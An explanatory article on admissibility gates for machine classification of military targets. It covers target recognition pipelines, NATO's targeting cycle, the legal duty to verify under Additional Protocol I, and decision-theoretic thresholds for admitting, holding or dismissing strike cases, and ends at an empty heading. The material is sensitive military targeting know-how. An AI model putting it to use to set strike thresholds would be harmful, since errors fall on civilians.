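# Admissibility Gates on Target Classification

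## What an admissibility gate does, and where it sits in targeting

An admissibility gate is a check made after a machine classifies a person or object as a military target and before a person or weapon acts on that classification. The case goes forward only if the evidence for it meets requirements people set in advance. Armed forces use software to pick out possible targets from video, radar returns, phone records and other data. Because the software makes mistakes, the gate is meant to stop weakly supported cases.

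Suppose a drone's infrared camera picks up a boxy vehicle parked behind a farm. It could be a mobile rocket launcher or an ice-cream van, a comparison the international lawyer Aurel Sari makes in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). An automatic target recognition system, which finds and labels targets in sensor data, typically handles such an image in two steps, according to the textbook chapter *Definitions and Performance Measures*. The first stage marks anything that stands out from the background. A classifier then discards the clutter and assigns a category to what remains. The system outputs a short report with a location, a label and a probability estimate, such as "rocket launcher, 0.8".

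A gate could still stop the case at several points. The software could drop it before an analyst sees it because 0.8 is too low. An analyst could hold it until a second sensor has looked for launch rails. Much later, a crew about to release a weapon could find that the first vehicle drove off an hour ago and a different one is in their sights. If the case passes every check, the crew strikes the vehicle behind the farm.

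### Inputs, test and outcomes

A gate takes in the proposed classification, its score, the evidence behind the score and the requirements for the action being considered. It then compares the evidence with the requirements. The simplest gate compares one number with a threshold and admits the classification if its support reaches that level. A fuller gate checks a list of conditions.

*OperAItor* (2026), a framework for running chemical plants with AI agents, has a gate of the fuller kind and uses the word "admissibility" for it. Each command that an agent proposes comes with a record of its supporting evidence, the authority it needs, the confidence it requires and whether its effects are reversible. The gate checks that the cited evidence exists in a trusted log rather than relying on the agent's explanation alone. It returns rejected commands with codes for what was wrong and suggested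 remedies. The design shows how a gate can reject a confident proposal for lack of evidence. Conditions on a battlefield are very different, partly because a plant's engineers control the log in a way that no army controls its intelligence.

A gate can admit a case, hold it, or dismiss it. An admitted case proceeds, often only to the next gate. A held case waits for more evidence or review, and no force is used in the meantime. A dismissed case is dropped as a target. A single score can easily obscure the difference between holding and dismissing. For example, a vehicle seen through fog and a vehicle seen clearly with a serving hatch in its side may both score below the threshold, but only the first gives any reason to look again. *Verifiable Provenance and Watermarking for Generative AI* (2026) explicitly proposes adding a hold to a force's rules of engagement. If the probability that a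 piece of evidence is authentic fell below a set threshold, the commander would defer the use of force and seek further verification. The proposal concerns faked evidence rather than mistaken vehicles, but the mechanism is the same.

The function goes by other names. *Confident AI* (2022) uses "sufficiency" for the requirement that a prediction reach a set confidence before anyone acts on it; engineers more often call this a confidence threshold. In machine learning, a "reject option" lets the classifier decline to classify a case. *Performance measures for classification systems with rejection* (2015) treats this as two coupled parts, a classifier that assigns labels and a rejection system that marks each label 1 (withhold) or 0 (keep). With *n* cases ranked by confidence, the system keeps the labels for the top *k* and withholds the other *n* − *k*. In target recognition, a "declaration"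 is a decision to give an object a label, and withholding the label is a non-declaration. NATO's nearest term is target validation.

An admissibility gate differs slightly from the reject option and from validation. The reject option uses only confidence, so it cannot stop a case that scores high on thin evidence, and it does not separate held cases from dismissed ones. Validation includes a legal review, which a confidence score does not cover.

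*Confident AI* also describes how a system can avoid rejection by falling back to broader labels until its confidence is high enough. A system that cannot identify the type of tank may still classify the object as a tank with high confidence. In targeting, this helps only if forces may lawfully attack everything under the broader label. "Large vehicle" would score very well for the object behind the farm, but it would not help because the label also covers the ice-cream van.

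### The targeting cycle as a series of filters

Armed forces had checks like this long before they had classifiers. *AJP-3.9*, NATO's doctrine for joint targeting, describes a process of selecting and prioritising targets and matching a response to them. It warns in its preface that calling something a "target" does not mean forces may lawfully engage it; a legal assessment has to come first.

*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), the longer study behind Sari's article, treats the NATO cycle as a series of filters that shrink a pool of candidates. The outermost filter is political. The North Atlantic Council, NATO's governing body, defines which sets of targets planners may consider. Staff then locate and identify things of interest (discovery) and work out what each one is, what it does and how much it matters to the adversary (development). Candidates that meet the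 standard go on a Candidate Target List and wait. Quality control tests whether the intelligence is accurate and current. At validation, reviewers check whether the candidate is a lawful military objective and whether an attack would comply with the rules of engagement. Staff then nominate and rank validated targets, and the approved ones go to the commands that will strike them. Finally, before engaging, the operators must obtain positive identification, which is confirmation that the person or object they are about to strike is the validated target.

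Quality control, validation and positive identification all work as gates, and targets on the Candidate Target List are on hold. Ranking is a different kind of filter that orders targets by their value to the commander's plan. A high rank is not further evidence that a vehicle is a launcher.

The vehicle behind the farm would probably not go through all of this, since it can drive away. NATO uses dynamic targeting for targets that nobody detected, located or selected in time. This compresses the cycle into seven steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess. The criteria stay the same, but staff apply them faster and less formally. According to American doctrine cited by Sari, such targets might not be characterised in the same detail before the strike. The gates in dynamic targeting therefore have less evidence to test, and a hold carries more risk, because the target may be gone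 when the evidence arrives.

### Five places to go wrong

The cycle shows where in an organisation a check can sit, but a different division of the work is more useful for seeing what kind of mistake a check can catch. In *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, Renato Wolf (2025) breaks the work into stages and points out that an error at any of them can put a civilian under attack. For the vehicle, the stages are as follows.

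1. Legal qualification is the decision that a kind of person or object, here enemy rocket launchers, may lawfully be attacked. If lawyers get this wrong, forces will attack a whole class of civilians or civilian objects on purpose.
2. Someone chooses the method of classification: soldiers on the spot, analysts with data, or software with a person confirming. A method may have limits that make it confuse launchers with vans however carefully people apply it.
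3. Someone chooses the features that will count as signs of a launcher, such as outline or heat. Civilian vehicles may show the same features.
4. Classification assigns this particular vehicle to the class of targets or of non-targets. The software or the person may misread the image and see features that are not there.
5. If the strike comes later, someone must identify and locate the same vehicle again, and may find the wrong one.

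A gate on the classification score mainly affects the fourth stage. If lawyers wrongly qualify a haulage firm's lorries as military objectives in the first stage, the classifier could label every lorry correctly and the gate could admit each one on excellent evidence, but every strike would hit a civilian object.

The gate cannot affect the fifth stage either. Wolf's example is the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war. The attackers mistook the embassy for another building; they did not believe that an embassy was a lawful target. Wolf argues that the legal duty to do everything feasible to verify a target covers all the stages, since sloppy identification would otherwise undo careful qualification.

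Soldiers who meet a possible target face to face usually need only one of the last two stages. They ask either whether the person is a member of the armed group or whether this is the particular person on the list. Software that works from stored data makes both stages necessary, because it may classify someone whose whereabouts nobody knows. In 2024 the Israeli magazine *+972* reported that separate systems handled the two stages. It said that one, Lavender, rated most of Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants, and that the other, "Where's Daddy?", alerted operators when a listed person reached home. The report's accuracy is disputed. Israel has answered media reports by pointing to a broader process in which, it says, targets are verified as they would be without such software. Wolf uses the account as an illustration and does not vouch for it.

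Engineers often use "identification" to mean a finer level of labelling. *Definitions and Performance Measures* mentions a programme that counted people on foot as "identified" once it had established that they were carrying large weapons and not lumber or farm tools. In Wolf's terms that is classification, because nobody in that test had found out who the people were.

### Gates in software and gates in weapons

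A decision-support system analyses data and proposes targets or actions, but leaves the decision to a person. One example is Project Maven, an American programme that detects, classifies and tracks objects in video and satellite imagery. Sari finds such tools in use at every stage of the targeting cycle, though no existing system automates the whole cycle. A person always makes at least one decision between a tool's output and any use of force.

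The gate in such a system therefore tends to have two parts. A threshold in the software determines which cases become proposals, and a person then confirms or rejects each one. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, a fictional case by a group that campaigns on civilian harm, shows how the parts can interact. Software gives a man named Christo a risk score of seven out of ten, the cut-off for membership of the opposing army. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips some of it and confirms the proposal. The case illustrates that a second check adds little if the reviewer has no time to look at anything new, but it provides no data on real review times.

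Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention. A remotely piloted drone does not qualify if its operator makes those decisions. The operator of an autonomous weapon may not know exactly which target it will strike, or when and where, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. States have not agreed on a dedicated treaty. Anews reported that a review conference in November 2026 settled on two more years of work on an instrument whose legal force is still undecided.

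In these weapons the last gate runs inside the machine as a target profile, the set of sensed conditions under which the weapon treats an object as a target. Richard Moyes, who developed the idea in a 2019 paper for the British organisation Article 36, starts with the landmine. An anti-personnel mine may fire when something presses on it with more than about 10 kilograms. The spring is the only gate, and it responds the same way to a soldier and a farmer. Moyes notes that a very narrow profile may miss real targets whose sensor data do not fit closely enough, while a crude one risks force against things nobody meant to attack. For example, a weapon that homes in on the heat of vehicle engines could hit a civilian lorry while working as designed.

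The Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area and looks for radar emissions, has a more discriminating gate. It compares each signal with a library of hostile air-defence radars, dives on a confirmed match and aborts if the radar stops emitting. Sari points out that people did part of the gate's work before launch when they decided that such radars were military objectives, built the library and set the confidence that a match requires. The weapon applies those settings to an emitter that those people have not seen. The SPICE-250, a guided bomb, leaves more to the machine because its recognition mode matches camera images against learned features of a target type. A decision-support system can send an ambiguous match to an analyst, but a weapon operating alone can only do what its designers have provided for, such as keep searching or break off.

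### Two kinds of error, and two rates that look alike

A false positive is a non-target that the system classifies as a target. A false negative is a real target that the system fails to classify as one. In a hypothetical example, a system examines 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are rocket launchers.

| | Classified as launcher | Not classified as launcher | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Launchers | 90 | 10 | 100 |
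| Other vehicles | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 189 | 9,811 | 10,000 |

The system misses 10 of the 100 launchers, a false negative rate of 10%. It wrongly flags 99 of the 9,900 other vehicles, so its false positive rate, the share of non-targets that it classifies as targets, is 1%. Despite this low rate, 99 of the 189 vehicles it flags are not launchers. Its false discovery rate, the share of cases classified as targets that are not targets, is therefore about 52%.

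The two figures differ because launchers are rare. A small share of the many harmless vehicles outnumbers a large share of the few launchers. If half of the 10,000 vehicles were launchers, the same system would flag 4,500 launchers and 50 harmless vehicles, and the false discovery rate would fall to about 1.1%. Calculating the false discovery rate from the false positive rate therefore requires the base rate, which is the share of real targets among everything examined.

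Engineers distinguish the two rates by their denominators. *Definitions and Performance Measures* separates truth-normalised measures, which divide by a count of what is actually there, from a report-normalised one, which divides by a count of what the system reported. It also lists "false alarm rates" per image frame, per square kilometre and per unit of time, which differ from both rates above. In video, a single rock could produce 30 false alarms a second.

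Legal writing is less careful. Wolf first defines the rate of false positives as a share of non-targets. He later supposes that people who fully match a set of features are targets with 99% probability, and gives the rate of false positives as 1 in 100, but that figure is a false discovery rate. The mistake doesn't undermine his argument, but the same confusion might lead a commander to misread a test report. "One per cent false positives" could mean that one flagged vehicle in a hundred is harmless or, with the counts in the table, that more than half of them are.

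## How much certainty the law of war requires

A gate compares evidence with a requirement, and the law of armed conflict supplies part of that requirement. The central rule is in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, that it has no special protection of the kind hospitals have, and that no other rule in the Protocol forbids the attack.

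Article 52(2) sets two conditions for an object to be a military objective. The object's nature, location, purpose or use must make an effective contribution to military action. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A rocket launcher meets the first condition by its nature, while an ice-cream van could meet it through use, for instance if fighters were moving rockets in it.

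### The duty to verify

Article 57 does not specify a percentage of certainty or a list of steps. Sari traces this to the negotiations, where the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explained that it had proposed flexible wording so that each party could make the rule more precise for its own forces. Some features of the duty are still fairly clear.

The required certainty concerns the particular person or object under attack. Even if rocket launchers are lawful targets, someone still has to find out whether a given vehicle is one. Sari cites the *Strugar* judgment on the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik. The judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target, found none, and did not accept as a defence the claim that enemy forces might have been somewhere inside the walls.

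The duty also applies to junior personnel. At the treaty conference, Switzerland and Austria thought only senior commanders could realistically bear it. The British manual now extends it to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. Its test is whether the person has any discretion in how the attack is carried out, so an analyst who can approve or reject a system's proposals may well bear part of the duty.

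The drafters considered a text under which attackers "shall ensure" that they had identified a military objective, and rejected it as unrealistic. The duty therefore concerns effort and not outcome. A crew that hits the van after careful checks may have complied, while a crew that hits a launcher without checking anything may have broken the rule. The effort also has to continue until the attack. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, putting someone on an approved target list does not discharge the duty, because the intelligence has to stay current. (How this works for an autonomous weapon that finds its target after launch is in dispute.)

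### States outside the treaty, and cases of doubt

The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey have not joined Additional Protocol I. Customary international law, which arises from general practice accepted as law, imposes many of the same duties on them. Sari treats the duty to verify as customary, and Wolf thinks the customary rule probably covers conflicts with armed groups as well as wars between states. This matters for software that looks for members of armed groups, because the Protocol mainly governs wars between states.

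Under Article 50(1), if there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) similarly requires the attacker, in case of doubt, to presume that objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship, are not contributing to military action.

The second rule covers doubt about how someone is using a school or a house. Its wording does not clearly cover doubt about what an object is, as with the vehicle behind the farm. An attacker who does not know whether the vehicle is a launcher or a van has to rely on the duty to verify and on the basic rule of distinction, which allows attacks only on military objectives.

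The presumptions' status in customary law has been more controversial. Earlier editions of the US Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* denied that custom contained any legal presumption of civilian status. The July 2023 edition, which Sari (2026) cites, instead requires commanders to presume that persons and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

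The new text settles which presumption an American commander starts from. It leaves fairly open how much information he needs to overcome that presumption, because "indicates" could mean a little or a lot. On Sari's reading, the manual requires an honest, good-faith belief, and speculation is not enough. Being a male of military age cannot by itself justify an attack. A gate that admitted people on the basis of a single demographic feature would fail even this low standard.

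### The four components of verification

Sari divides verification into gathering information, assessing its reliability, legal characterization and individuation. The vehicle behind the farm illustrates each of these.

Somebody first has to gather information about the vehicle and its surroundings. This includes the infrared image and anything known about enemy rocket units in the district, because whether the vehicle meets the definition of a military objective depends on the circumstances at the time.

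The next step is to assess how reliable the information received is. The image may be an hour old, or it may show an enemy decoy. The classifier's score of 0.8 is one of several items to weigh in this step. The US manual lists reviewing the accuracy and reliability of the information as the first of its feasible precautions.

Legal characterization applies the law to the facts. A working enemy launcher qualifies as a military objective by its nature. A van full of rockets may qualify by its use, and may stop qualifying once fighters unload it.

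Individuation means confirming that the vehicle in the crew's sights is the one the evidence is about. Even strong evidence about one vehicle does not apply to a similar one that has taken its place.

Each stage of NATO's targeting cycle, from discovery to positive identification, does part of this work, and Sari concludes that no single stage fulfils the duty. The same must be true of a gate on a classification score, which tests only part of the second component.

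With an autonomous weapon, people and the machine share the work of classifying a target. For the Harpy, a radar-hunting munition, only the legal characterization is left entirely to people. The weapon's part is still modest, because it recognises a target by its hostile emission, the feature that defines the class. The SPICE-250 looks for learned features that are proxies for the legal ones, so its verification can be no more reliable than the link between the two.

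### How sure is sure enough

States and experts have described the required certainty in several ways, some of which Sari collects. The last column below applies each description to the vehicle, assuming an 80% probability that it is a launcher. Whether a score of 0.8 corresponds to an 80% probability is a separate problem.

| Who | Wording | Would 80% be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| ICRC commentary (1987) | Call for more information even if the doubt is slight | No, look again first |
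| United Kingdom | Benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is substantial | Depends on whether 20% is substantial |
| Norway | More likely than not a lawful target | Yes |
| France, Spain | Reasonable certainty | Unclear |
| United States | Honest, good-faith belief that goes beyond speculation | Probably, if there are facts behind it |

Most writers reject the ICRC's version as unrealistic, since intelligence in war is rarely complete. But the other versions differ enough that allies looking at the same vehicle could reach different conclusions.

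Courts and manuals also use "reasonable belief" and "the reasonable commander", neither of which specifies a degree of certainty. Under a reasonable belief test, the attacker must have had good grounds for his belief, given what he knew. Laurie Blank, in *The Law of Armed Conflict*, cites the judgment against Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general tried over attacks on civilians in Sarajevo. The prosecutor had to prove that a reasonable person in the circumstances could not have believed that the victim was a combatant. This is a test for criminal guilt, so a soldier could be innocent under it even if he had verified the target poorly.

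The reasonable commander is an imaginary person whose judgment is the standard for assessing a real commander's decisions. The phrase appears in the report of the committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia. The committee doubted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would weigh military advantage and civilian harm alike. That passage concerns proportionality, the rule against excessive incidental harm to civilians. Canada's manual applies a similar test to verification, based on whether the commander did what a reasonable person would have done. The test works best after the event, when a court can look at everything the commander knew, so it gives little help to an engineer who has to choose a gate's setting in advance.

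NATO's standard for positive identification is "reasonable certainty", which describes a degree of certainty, though a vague one. Sari cites writers who regard such standards as policy for putting the law into practice rather than as proof of a legal threshold.

"Near certainty" is also a policy standard. The best-known example is the Obama administration's 2013 guidance on strikes outside areas of active hostilities, which required near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not injure or kill non-combatants. Later administrations rewrote those rules, which did not require changing the law.

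Blank argues that soldiers easily lose sight of this difference. After two decades of counterinsurgency under tight rules, many commanders seem to believe that the law itself demanded the restraint. She warns that if a war against an equal opponent takes away the satellites and drones that made those rules workable, soldiers who think the law requires near certainty could decide that it is impossible to follow and give up on it. She is just as worried that armies could instead interpret the rules so loosely that they allow almost anything.

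### Corn's "quantum of information"

In *Targeting, Command Judgment, and a Proposed Quantum of Information Component*, Geoffrey Corn (2012) tries to define "reasonable" more precisely. Corn, a law professor and former US Army legal adviser, points out that the law defines lawful targets in some detail but doesn't settle how much information a commander needs before concluding that something is one. The ICRC commentary, for example, forbids attacks on civilian buildings near the front unless it is "certain" that they hold enemy combatants or military objectives, but doesn't specify how much information certainty requires.

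Corn borrows his answer from American law on searches and seizures. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable ones, and courts require stronger justification for more serious intrusions. A police officer needs "reasonable suspicion" to stop a person in the street and pat down their outer clothing. The officer must be able to state at least one fact that, in light of his experience, supports the suspicion, and a hunch is not enough. The next higher standard is "probable cause", a fair probability based on the facts.

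Other branches of American law require even more certainty. In *Addington v. Texas*, the Supreme Court decided how much proof a state needs to confine someone to a psychiatric hospital indefinitely. It found "more likely than not" too weak, partly because everyone behaves oddly at times. It found proof beyond reasonable doubt too strict, because psychiatric diagnosis might never reach it. The Court chose a standard between the two, "clear and convincing evidence", based on how serious a mistake would be and how much proof anyone could realistically produce.

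Corn bases the required level of certainty on a target's presumed status rather than the severity of the intrusion, because an attack is nearly always destructive. A commander would need reasonable suspicion to attack enemy troops, equipment and facilities, and probable cause to attack civilian places and objects that may have become military objectives. Corn sets the standard for enemy targets low partly to allow for "templated" fires, in which artillery fires at places where enemy doctrine and intelligence estimates predict hostile guns, although nobody has seen any there.

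Civilians lose protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Corn's standard would require it to be more likely than not that a suspected civilian is doing so. He asks for more than a fair probability here because a mistake about a person is almost always fatal, and because a fair probability can leave other explanations open. He treats suspected fighters far from any active battlefield as a separate category, and suggests that a more demanding standard may be appropriate the less a target resembles a uniformed enemy.

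Under this scheme, someone reviewing a strike could ask whether the facts reached the level required for that kind of target, instead of asking only whether the commander was reasonable. Soldiers could train on the levels, and a gate could apply different requirements to tanks, buildings and people. Corn does not claim that the scheme would remove subjective judgment. He borrows from police rules only the idea that the required information should rise with the risk of error, and he does not want the rules themselves applied on the battlefield.

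The scheme has a problem with machine classification that Corn, writing about commanders in 2012, had little reason to consider. The required level of certainty depends on whether the object is presumptively military or presumptively civilian, which is still in question for the vehicle behind the farm. Suspicion is enough to attack it if it counts as enemy equipment, but the commander needs probable cause if it counts as a civilian vehicle. One way to resolve this is to start from the civilian presumption, as the US manual now does. The lowest level would then apply only once other evidence had established that the object belongs to the enemy, so a classifier's label could not lower the level of certainty required to act on it.

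### Whether the standard can be a number

The best argument for a legal floor is that a software threshold has to be a number, so somebody will choose one whatever the lawyers decide. Norway's "more likely than not" standard already amounts to a floor of just over 50%. Investigators could check afterwards whether a force had respected the floor, and a commander under pressure could not quietly set the threshold below it.

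Wolf's analysis gives this view some support, though he proposes no figure. The signs a classifier can observe never correlate perfectly with a person's legal status, so every classification is a matter of probability and raises the question of how much probability is enough, even if nobody answers it. He therefore counts measuring the error rate as a precaution in its own right. Without that measurement, a commander cannot judge whether the method distinguishes well enough between targets and civilians, or how many mistakes a further check would prevent.

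Sari, by contrast, considers the search for a fixed threshold misconceived because the certainty required depends on the military advantage at stake and the danger that a misidentification would bring. A ship's crew with seconds to decide about a fast object heading straight at them is in a different position from a drone crew watching a parked vehicle. If both had to meet the same threshold, the ship could be sunk before its crew was certain enough to fire, or the drone crew could strike recklessly on too little evidence.

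Blank adds that the law has to work for armies with very different equipment, and for the same army when its sensors fail. A numerical threshold for certainty that only a modern sensor network can reach would be useless to a force without one. She sees the law as a method for making decisions rather than a checklist, and is uneasy about a steady drift towards demanding certainty, which she attributes partly to technology.

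The share of a weapon's strikes that are mistakes depends on where it is used, even when the weapon and its test results are the same. Charles Trumbull's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Lieber Institute, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a flying weapon that correctly identifies 99% of enemy armoured vehicles but also mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. If a force sent out enough of these weapons to attack everything they identified as an armoured vehicle, then over a front line with 20 armoured vehicles and 10 buses, they would attack about 20 vehicles and one bus. Over a town with 2 armoured vehicles and 50 buses, they would attack about 2 vehicles and 5 buses, so most of the strikes would be mistakes.

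Trumbull's remedy is to restrict the deployment. The operator could use the weapon at night and keep it at least 500 feet from schools, where the buses are parked. The exclusion zone reduces mistakes because the weapon encounters fewer buses. Flying at night mainly reduces the harm from a mistake, since a bus hit then is probably empty, but it doesn't make classification more accurate. If the law did set a minimum level of certainty, it would have to apply to a weapon in a particular place and manner of use, because a figure for the weapon alone is of little use.

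A percentage can also hide how good the intelligence is. Two vehicles might both score 0.8, one from a single blurred frame and the other from an hour of clear video and an intercepted radio call. One more look might lower the first score to 0.1 but would probably not change the second much. American intelligence analysts have to state how likely something is and, separately, how confident they are in that judgment. Even the words for likelihood can mislead, since "likely" covers probabilities as low as 55%. Corn similarly distinguishes the amount of information a commander has from its quality.

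In *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025), Jessica Dorsey makes a more general version of the objection, arguing that decision-support systems continue a trend in which numbers displace legal and ethical judgment. One of her examples is the "non-combatant casualty cutoff value", a set figure for civilian deaths that has entered assessments of proportionality. Commanders may come to treat such a figure as the answer, although the law requires them to weigh things that have no common unit.

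Her argument is about proportionality, and it is weaker when applied to verification. Whether a vehicle is a launcher is a question of fact, and a probability is a sensible way to express doubt about a fact. But there is still a risk that people stop looking once the number is high enough. A probability floor therefore makes more sense as one of several conditions, alongside requirements on the quality and age of the evidence. If it were the whole legal standard, a classification based on the blurred frame would be accepted on the same terms as one based on the hour of video.

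### What "feasible" means

The duty is to do everything feasible, so what it requires depends on what "feasible" means. Several states declared when they ratified the Protocol that feasible precautions are those that are practicable or practically possible, taking into account all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. According to Sari, the military considerations include the risk to troops who would collect more information and competing demands on scarce reconnaissance aircraft. If the only drone in the area is protecting a patrol under fire, a second look at the vehicle behind the farm may not be feasible for now.

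Wolf considers a precaution feasible if its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military disadvantages. The benefit is mainly the number of civilians who would not be killed or injured. The disadvantages include delay, extra resources, danger to the attacker's own troops and a greater chance that the target escapes. He notes that this is unusual in the law of war. A state can cite such disadvantages as a reason for skipping a check, but not as a defence for deliberately attacking civilians.

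Wolf gives the example of a better set of classification features that would halve wrong classifications but take longer to compute. If 20 of every 100 people flagged are not targets, the change spares 10 of them. If one in 100 is not a target, it spares one person for every 200 flagged. The same delay could be worth accepting in the first case and not in the second.

This reading is useful because it makes a force state the benefits and drawbacks of a check. But Wolf doesn't say how much delay is acceptable to save a life, and the force making the comparison has an interest in the result. He also says that this is not the proportionality test, which allows incidental harm unless it is excessive. Here the decision-maker only has to judge which of two quantities outweighs the other. One could also object that "practically possible" sounds stricter than "worthwhile", since many checks are possible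 but inconvenient. The declared definition permits Wolf's reading because it mentions military considerations, but it doesn't require a direct comparison of benefits and drawbacks.

A more serious worry is that a force could cite feasibility to drop one burdensome check after another until it verified nothing. Wolf answers that feasibility applies only above a minimum. An attack that omits a burdensome precaution must still satisfy the rules of distinction and proportionality. If a classification method has an extremely high error rate and the human operators do not correct the errors, using it may amount to an indiscriminate attack, which the Protocol prohibits however burdensome a better method would be. Sari cites a similar view, that attacking on mere suspicion in itself violates the principle of distinction.

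It is less clear how far above mere suspicion the minimum lies. Sari thinks feasibility also affects how much certainty the effort must produce, so a hard-pressed force may act on less. The rules on doubt suggest otherwise, at least for persons, because Article 50(1) contains no exception for an attacker who lacked time or a drone. On that reading, feasibility limits how hard the attacker must look, but the presumption of civilian status still applies to any doubt that remains.

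Better equipment changes what is feasible without changing the rule. Blank insists that the law imposes the same obligations on all parties and does not oblige a state to buy advanced sensors. In practice, though, a force that already has another sensor overhead can easily take a second look, so it will find it harder to justify not taking one. The same reasoning should apply to an automated cross-check that takes a few seconds. If such a check is available and the vehicle is not about to move, it is difficult to see what military disadvantage could excuse skipping it.

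## How to set the threshold

Whoever configures the software has to enter a number for the threshold, even though lawyers may disagree about whether an 80% probability is enough to strike the vehicle behind the farm. They can use decision theory to choose that number by comparing how bad the gate's two possible mistakes would be.

Let *p* be the probability that the vehicle is a rocket launcher. If the gate admits the case and the vehicle is really an ice-cream van, the crew strikes a civilian object. Call the cost of that mistake *F*. If the gate dismisses the case and the vehicle is a launcher, the enemy keeps it, at a cost of *M*. Correct decisions cost nothing. Admitting the case then has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and dismissing it has an expected cost of *pM*. Admitting is the cheaper choice when

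(1 − *p*)*F* < *pM*, or equivalently *p* > *F*/(*F* + *M*).

The right-hand side is the threshold. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so nobody has to express either in money or lives.

| *F* as a multiple of *M* | Threshold |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 19 | 95% |
| 99 | 99% |
| 999 | 99.9% |

Norway's "more likely than not" is the right standard for someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad, though Norway probably didn't arrive at it that way. Someone who thinks hitting the van is 19 times as bad as losing the launcher should wait until they are 95% sure the target is the launcher.

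*M* and *F* differ from case to case. A launcher that is about to fire on a town has a higher *M* than one with a broken axle, and a van with a queue of children has a higher *F* than an empty one. This fits Sari's view that no single level of certainty suits every attack. *F* covers only the harm from a mistaken classification. If the vehicle is a launcher and civilians are standing next to it, the proportionality rule applies instead. The calculation assumes that *p* is a real probability, which a classifier's score may not be.

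The formula sets no lower limit on the threshold. If losing the launcher were nine times worse than hitting the van, the threshold would be 10%, and a crew could strike a vehicle that was nine times more likely to be harmless than not. Such a strike seems unlikely to meet any of the standards that states have published. A force that uses the formula therefore also needs a legal minimum for the threshold.

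### Adding the option to hold

A gate can also hold a case. Let *R* be the cost of doing so, including the drone time and the risk that the vehicle leaves. Holding is cheaper than admitting when *R* is less than (1 − *p*)*F*, and cheaper than dismissing when *R* is less than *pM*. The gate should therefore:

- admit when *p* is at least 1 − *R*/*F*
- dismiss when *p* is at most *R*/*M*
- hold in between.

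Engineers call this Chow's rule, after C. K. Chow, who developed it for machines that read printed characters. In the next table, *M* is 1, *F* is 19, and the penalty for holding varies.

| Cost of holding (*R*) | Dismiss at or below | Admit at or above |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | 5% | 99.7% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 98.9% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 97.4% |
| 0.95 | 95% | 95% |

At 80%, the vehicle behind the farm falls in the middle region in the first three rows, so it is held. The last row has no middle region. The region disappears when *R*, the penalty for holding, reaches *FM*/(*F* + *M*), which is 0.95 here. From that point, the gate has only two sensible outcomes and the original 95% threshold applies.

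The option to hold raises the standard for admission. If a drone can easily take another look, a classification with 95% confidence should wait, although the same classification would justify a strike if there were no time to look again. Similarly, under the legal duty to take feasible precautions, it is hard to excuse skipping an easy check.

The rule makes two simplifications that matter in practice. It assumes that holding does equal harm whatever the vehicle is, but delay mostly does damage when the vehicle is a launcher, which may fire or escape. It also ignores that somebody still has to decide after the second look and may still get it wrong, so *R* should include the expected harm from those later mistakes. If nobody has another sensor to send, the second look will not change *p*, and holding only postpones the choice.

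*An Investigation of the Effects of Correlation and Autocorrelation in Classifier Fusion* (Mindrup, 2005) applies the cost-based approach to combat identification. It combines misclassifications and non-declarations in a single cost function and gives each classifier an "indifference" window, a range of outputs in which misclassification is so likely that the system withholds a label. Mindrup tested the method on computer-generated data, where a researcher can choose the costs without having to defend them as a commander would.

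### When real targets are rare

Even a high threshold is of little use if people misjudge *p*, which they usually do because they forget how rare targets are. The launcher classifier in the earlier table has a 90% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate. If it examines 100,000 objects and 1% of them are targets, it will correctly flag 900 targets and wrongly flag 990 other objects. A flagged object then has only a 48% chance of being a target, so a gate with a 95% threshold should not admit it based on the flag alone.

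If engineers cut the false positive rate to 0.1%, the system will make 99 wrong classifications and 900 right ones. A flagged object then has a 90% chance of being a target, which is a great improvement but still below the 95% threshold. To reach it, they would have to cut the wrong classifications to about 47, or roughly one in every 2,100 harmless objects.

As in Trumbull's school bus example, the result also depends on where the force uses the system. Where only one object in 1,000 is a target, even the improved system would be right 90 times for about every 100 times it was wrong. A score threshold that is strict enough in one area can therefore be far too loose in another.

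Odds make it easier to see how much evidence a gate needs. A base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99 that a given object is a target, while 95% certainty means odds of 19 to 1. Reaching 95% certainty therefore requires evidence that is 19 × 99 = 1,881 times as likely to appear for a target as for any other object. The original system flags 90% of targets and 1% of other objects, so its flag is only 90 times as likely to appear for a target. The improved system's flag is 900 times as likely to.

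A second sensor can close this gap. If two sensors as good as the original system made independent errors, a target would be 90 × 90 = 8,100 times as likely as a non-target to be flagged by both. An object with both flags would then have about a 99% probability of being a target. But if the second sensor made the same mistakes as the first, its flag would add no evidence. Requiring both flags would also miss more targets, since sensors with independent errors would both flag only 81% of them.

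### Missed targets and wrongful strikes

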